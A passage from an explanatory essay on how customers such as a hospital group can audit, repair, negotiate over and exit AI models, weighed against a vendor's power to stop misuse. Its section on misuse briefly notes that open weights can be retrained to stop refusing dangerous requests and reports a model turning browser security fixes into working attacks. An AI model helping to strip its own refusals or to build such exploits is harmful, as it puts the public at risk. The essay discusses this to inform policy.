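- a test copy on which to rerun past cases
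- the previous version, for comparison
- a deadline by which the vendor must answer a fault report

The group could do a lot with only ordinary queries, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends as the minimum access for any auditor. The paper suggests treating an audit as a statistical test of a claim. Suppose the vendor claims that the model misjudges at most 2 per cent of patients. The group would then expect no more than about ten mistakes in 500 test cases. If it finds 20, the claim is very probably false, since a model with a 2 per cent error rate would make 20 or more mistakes only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

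Users can make some repairs without access to a model's weights. *AI Maintenance* (2023) compares looking after a model to servicing a car, and calibration to wheel alignment. If the model gives a group of patients a 10 per cent chance of needing intensive care and 20 per cent of them turn out to need it, the hospital's own software can correct the figure. But doubling every patient's figure would not change the order of the queue. To fix a model that ranks chest pain below a sprained ankle, the hospital would have to add its own rule or have the model retrained.

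Repair is also harder to define for AI than for a tractor. The Deere order limits repair to returning a machine to factory specifications. Nobody has a complete specification of how urgent every possible patient is, so a hospital's repair may look to the vendor like a modification. If the hospital retrained the model and a patient was harmed, the hospital and the vendor might well disagree about who was responsible.

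### Better terms before signing

A customer can negotiate some control if it does so before it depends on the vendor. The hospital group could ask for 60 days' notice of ordinary changes, the right to keep a model version for a year, and regular copies of the nurses' corrections. Each of these terms adds to the vendor's costs. To let customers keep a model version, for example, the vendor has to run an old model for fewer and fewer of them.

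Procurement rules can help buyers who don't know what to ask for. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when buying AI, for instance with terms on transferring knowledge and on moving data and models. If every public buyer requires the same terms, a vendor cannot undercut its rivals by omitting those terms. A small clinic that the rules don't cover may also benefit if vendors find it simpler to offer everyone the same contract.

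The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to document and test an exit plan for technology that supports critical functions. Testing is important because people tend to underestimate the work of switching, as many executives in Zapier's survey found when they tried to change AI vendors.

The hospital group could test its exit plan by sending 200 past cases a month to a second model. The main expense would be the doctors' time. It could also have nurses sort patients without any model for one day every quarter. This practice could also help a regulator. In the earlier example of a triage fault, suspending the model in its tenth year would have caused more deaths than the ten from leaving it on during the repair. If regular practice had kept deaths from a suspension below ten, the regulator could suspend the model, and its threat to do so would be credible again.

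These terms help only if the customer is willing to enforce them, and the local government managers in Girth's study often did not punish contractors they depended on. An automatic monthly export is more reliable than a right to request one during a dispute.

### When user control makes misuse harder to stop

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. Anyone with a copy can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then use it without anyone keeping a log. The vendor of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and block a newly discovered way around the model's refusals for every user at once.

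Attackers can already do real damage with open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that one such model, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's makers publish these fixes shortly before users receive them. If an attacker runs such a model on private machines, no vendor can notice and intervene.

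Keeping weights closed often only delays this, because open-weight models tend to catch up within months. The delay is still useful when defenders can use the time. Three months is long enough for a browser company to use the best closed model to find flaws in its browser and send out fixes. The delay helps less against dangers that no software update can remove, such as help with making a biological weapon.

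A hospital that downloads an already public model adds almost nothing to these risks, but a law entitling every customer to the weights of closed models would add a great deal. If 5,000 hospitals each held a copy, and each copy had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1 − 0.999<sup>5,000</sup>, or about 99 per cent. With five well-guarded copies, it would be about 0.5 per cent.

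Most of what the hospital group needs does not require the weights:

| Right | What it gives the customer | Effect on the vendor's power to stop misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Data export | Makes leaving easier | None, if patients' privacy is protected |
| Notice of changes | Time to test, prepare or leave | Very small, if emergency changes can come first and the notice after |
| Independent audit | Inspection by someone qualified | Small, if auditors work under confidentiality rules |
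| A fixed model version | Refusal of changes for a time | Moderate, since known weaknesses may remain |
| Retraining on the vendor's machines | Some ability to change the model | Moderate, since the vendor can screen the training data |
| The weights, with freedom to modify them | All four abilities | Very large, and irreversible if they leak |

Vendors can also use safety as an excuse for restrictions, so they should be able to name the misuse that each one prevents. They can do this for withholding the weights of a powerful model, but not for refusing to give a hospital the record of its own nurses' corrections.

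The ability to change a model is the hardest to restore safely. *Structured access* (2022) proposes a compromise: the developer keeps the weights but lets users study or modify the model through a controlled interface, with deeper access for approved researchers. It also suggests that a central organisation could host many developers' models and decide who could do what, so that vendors would not make every decision themselves. Without such an organisation, a vendor can withdraw access, as OpenAI did when it began closing its fine-tuning service.
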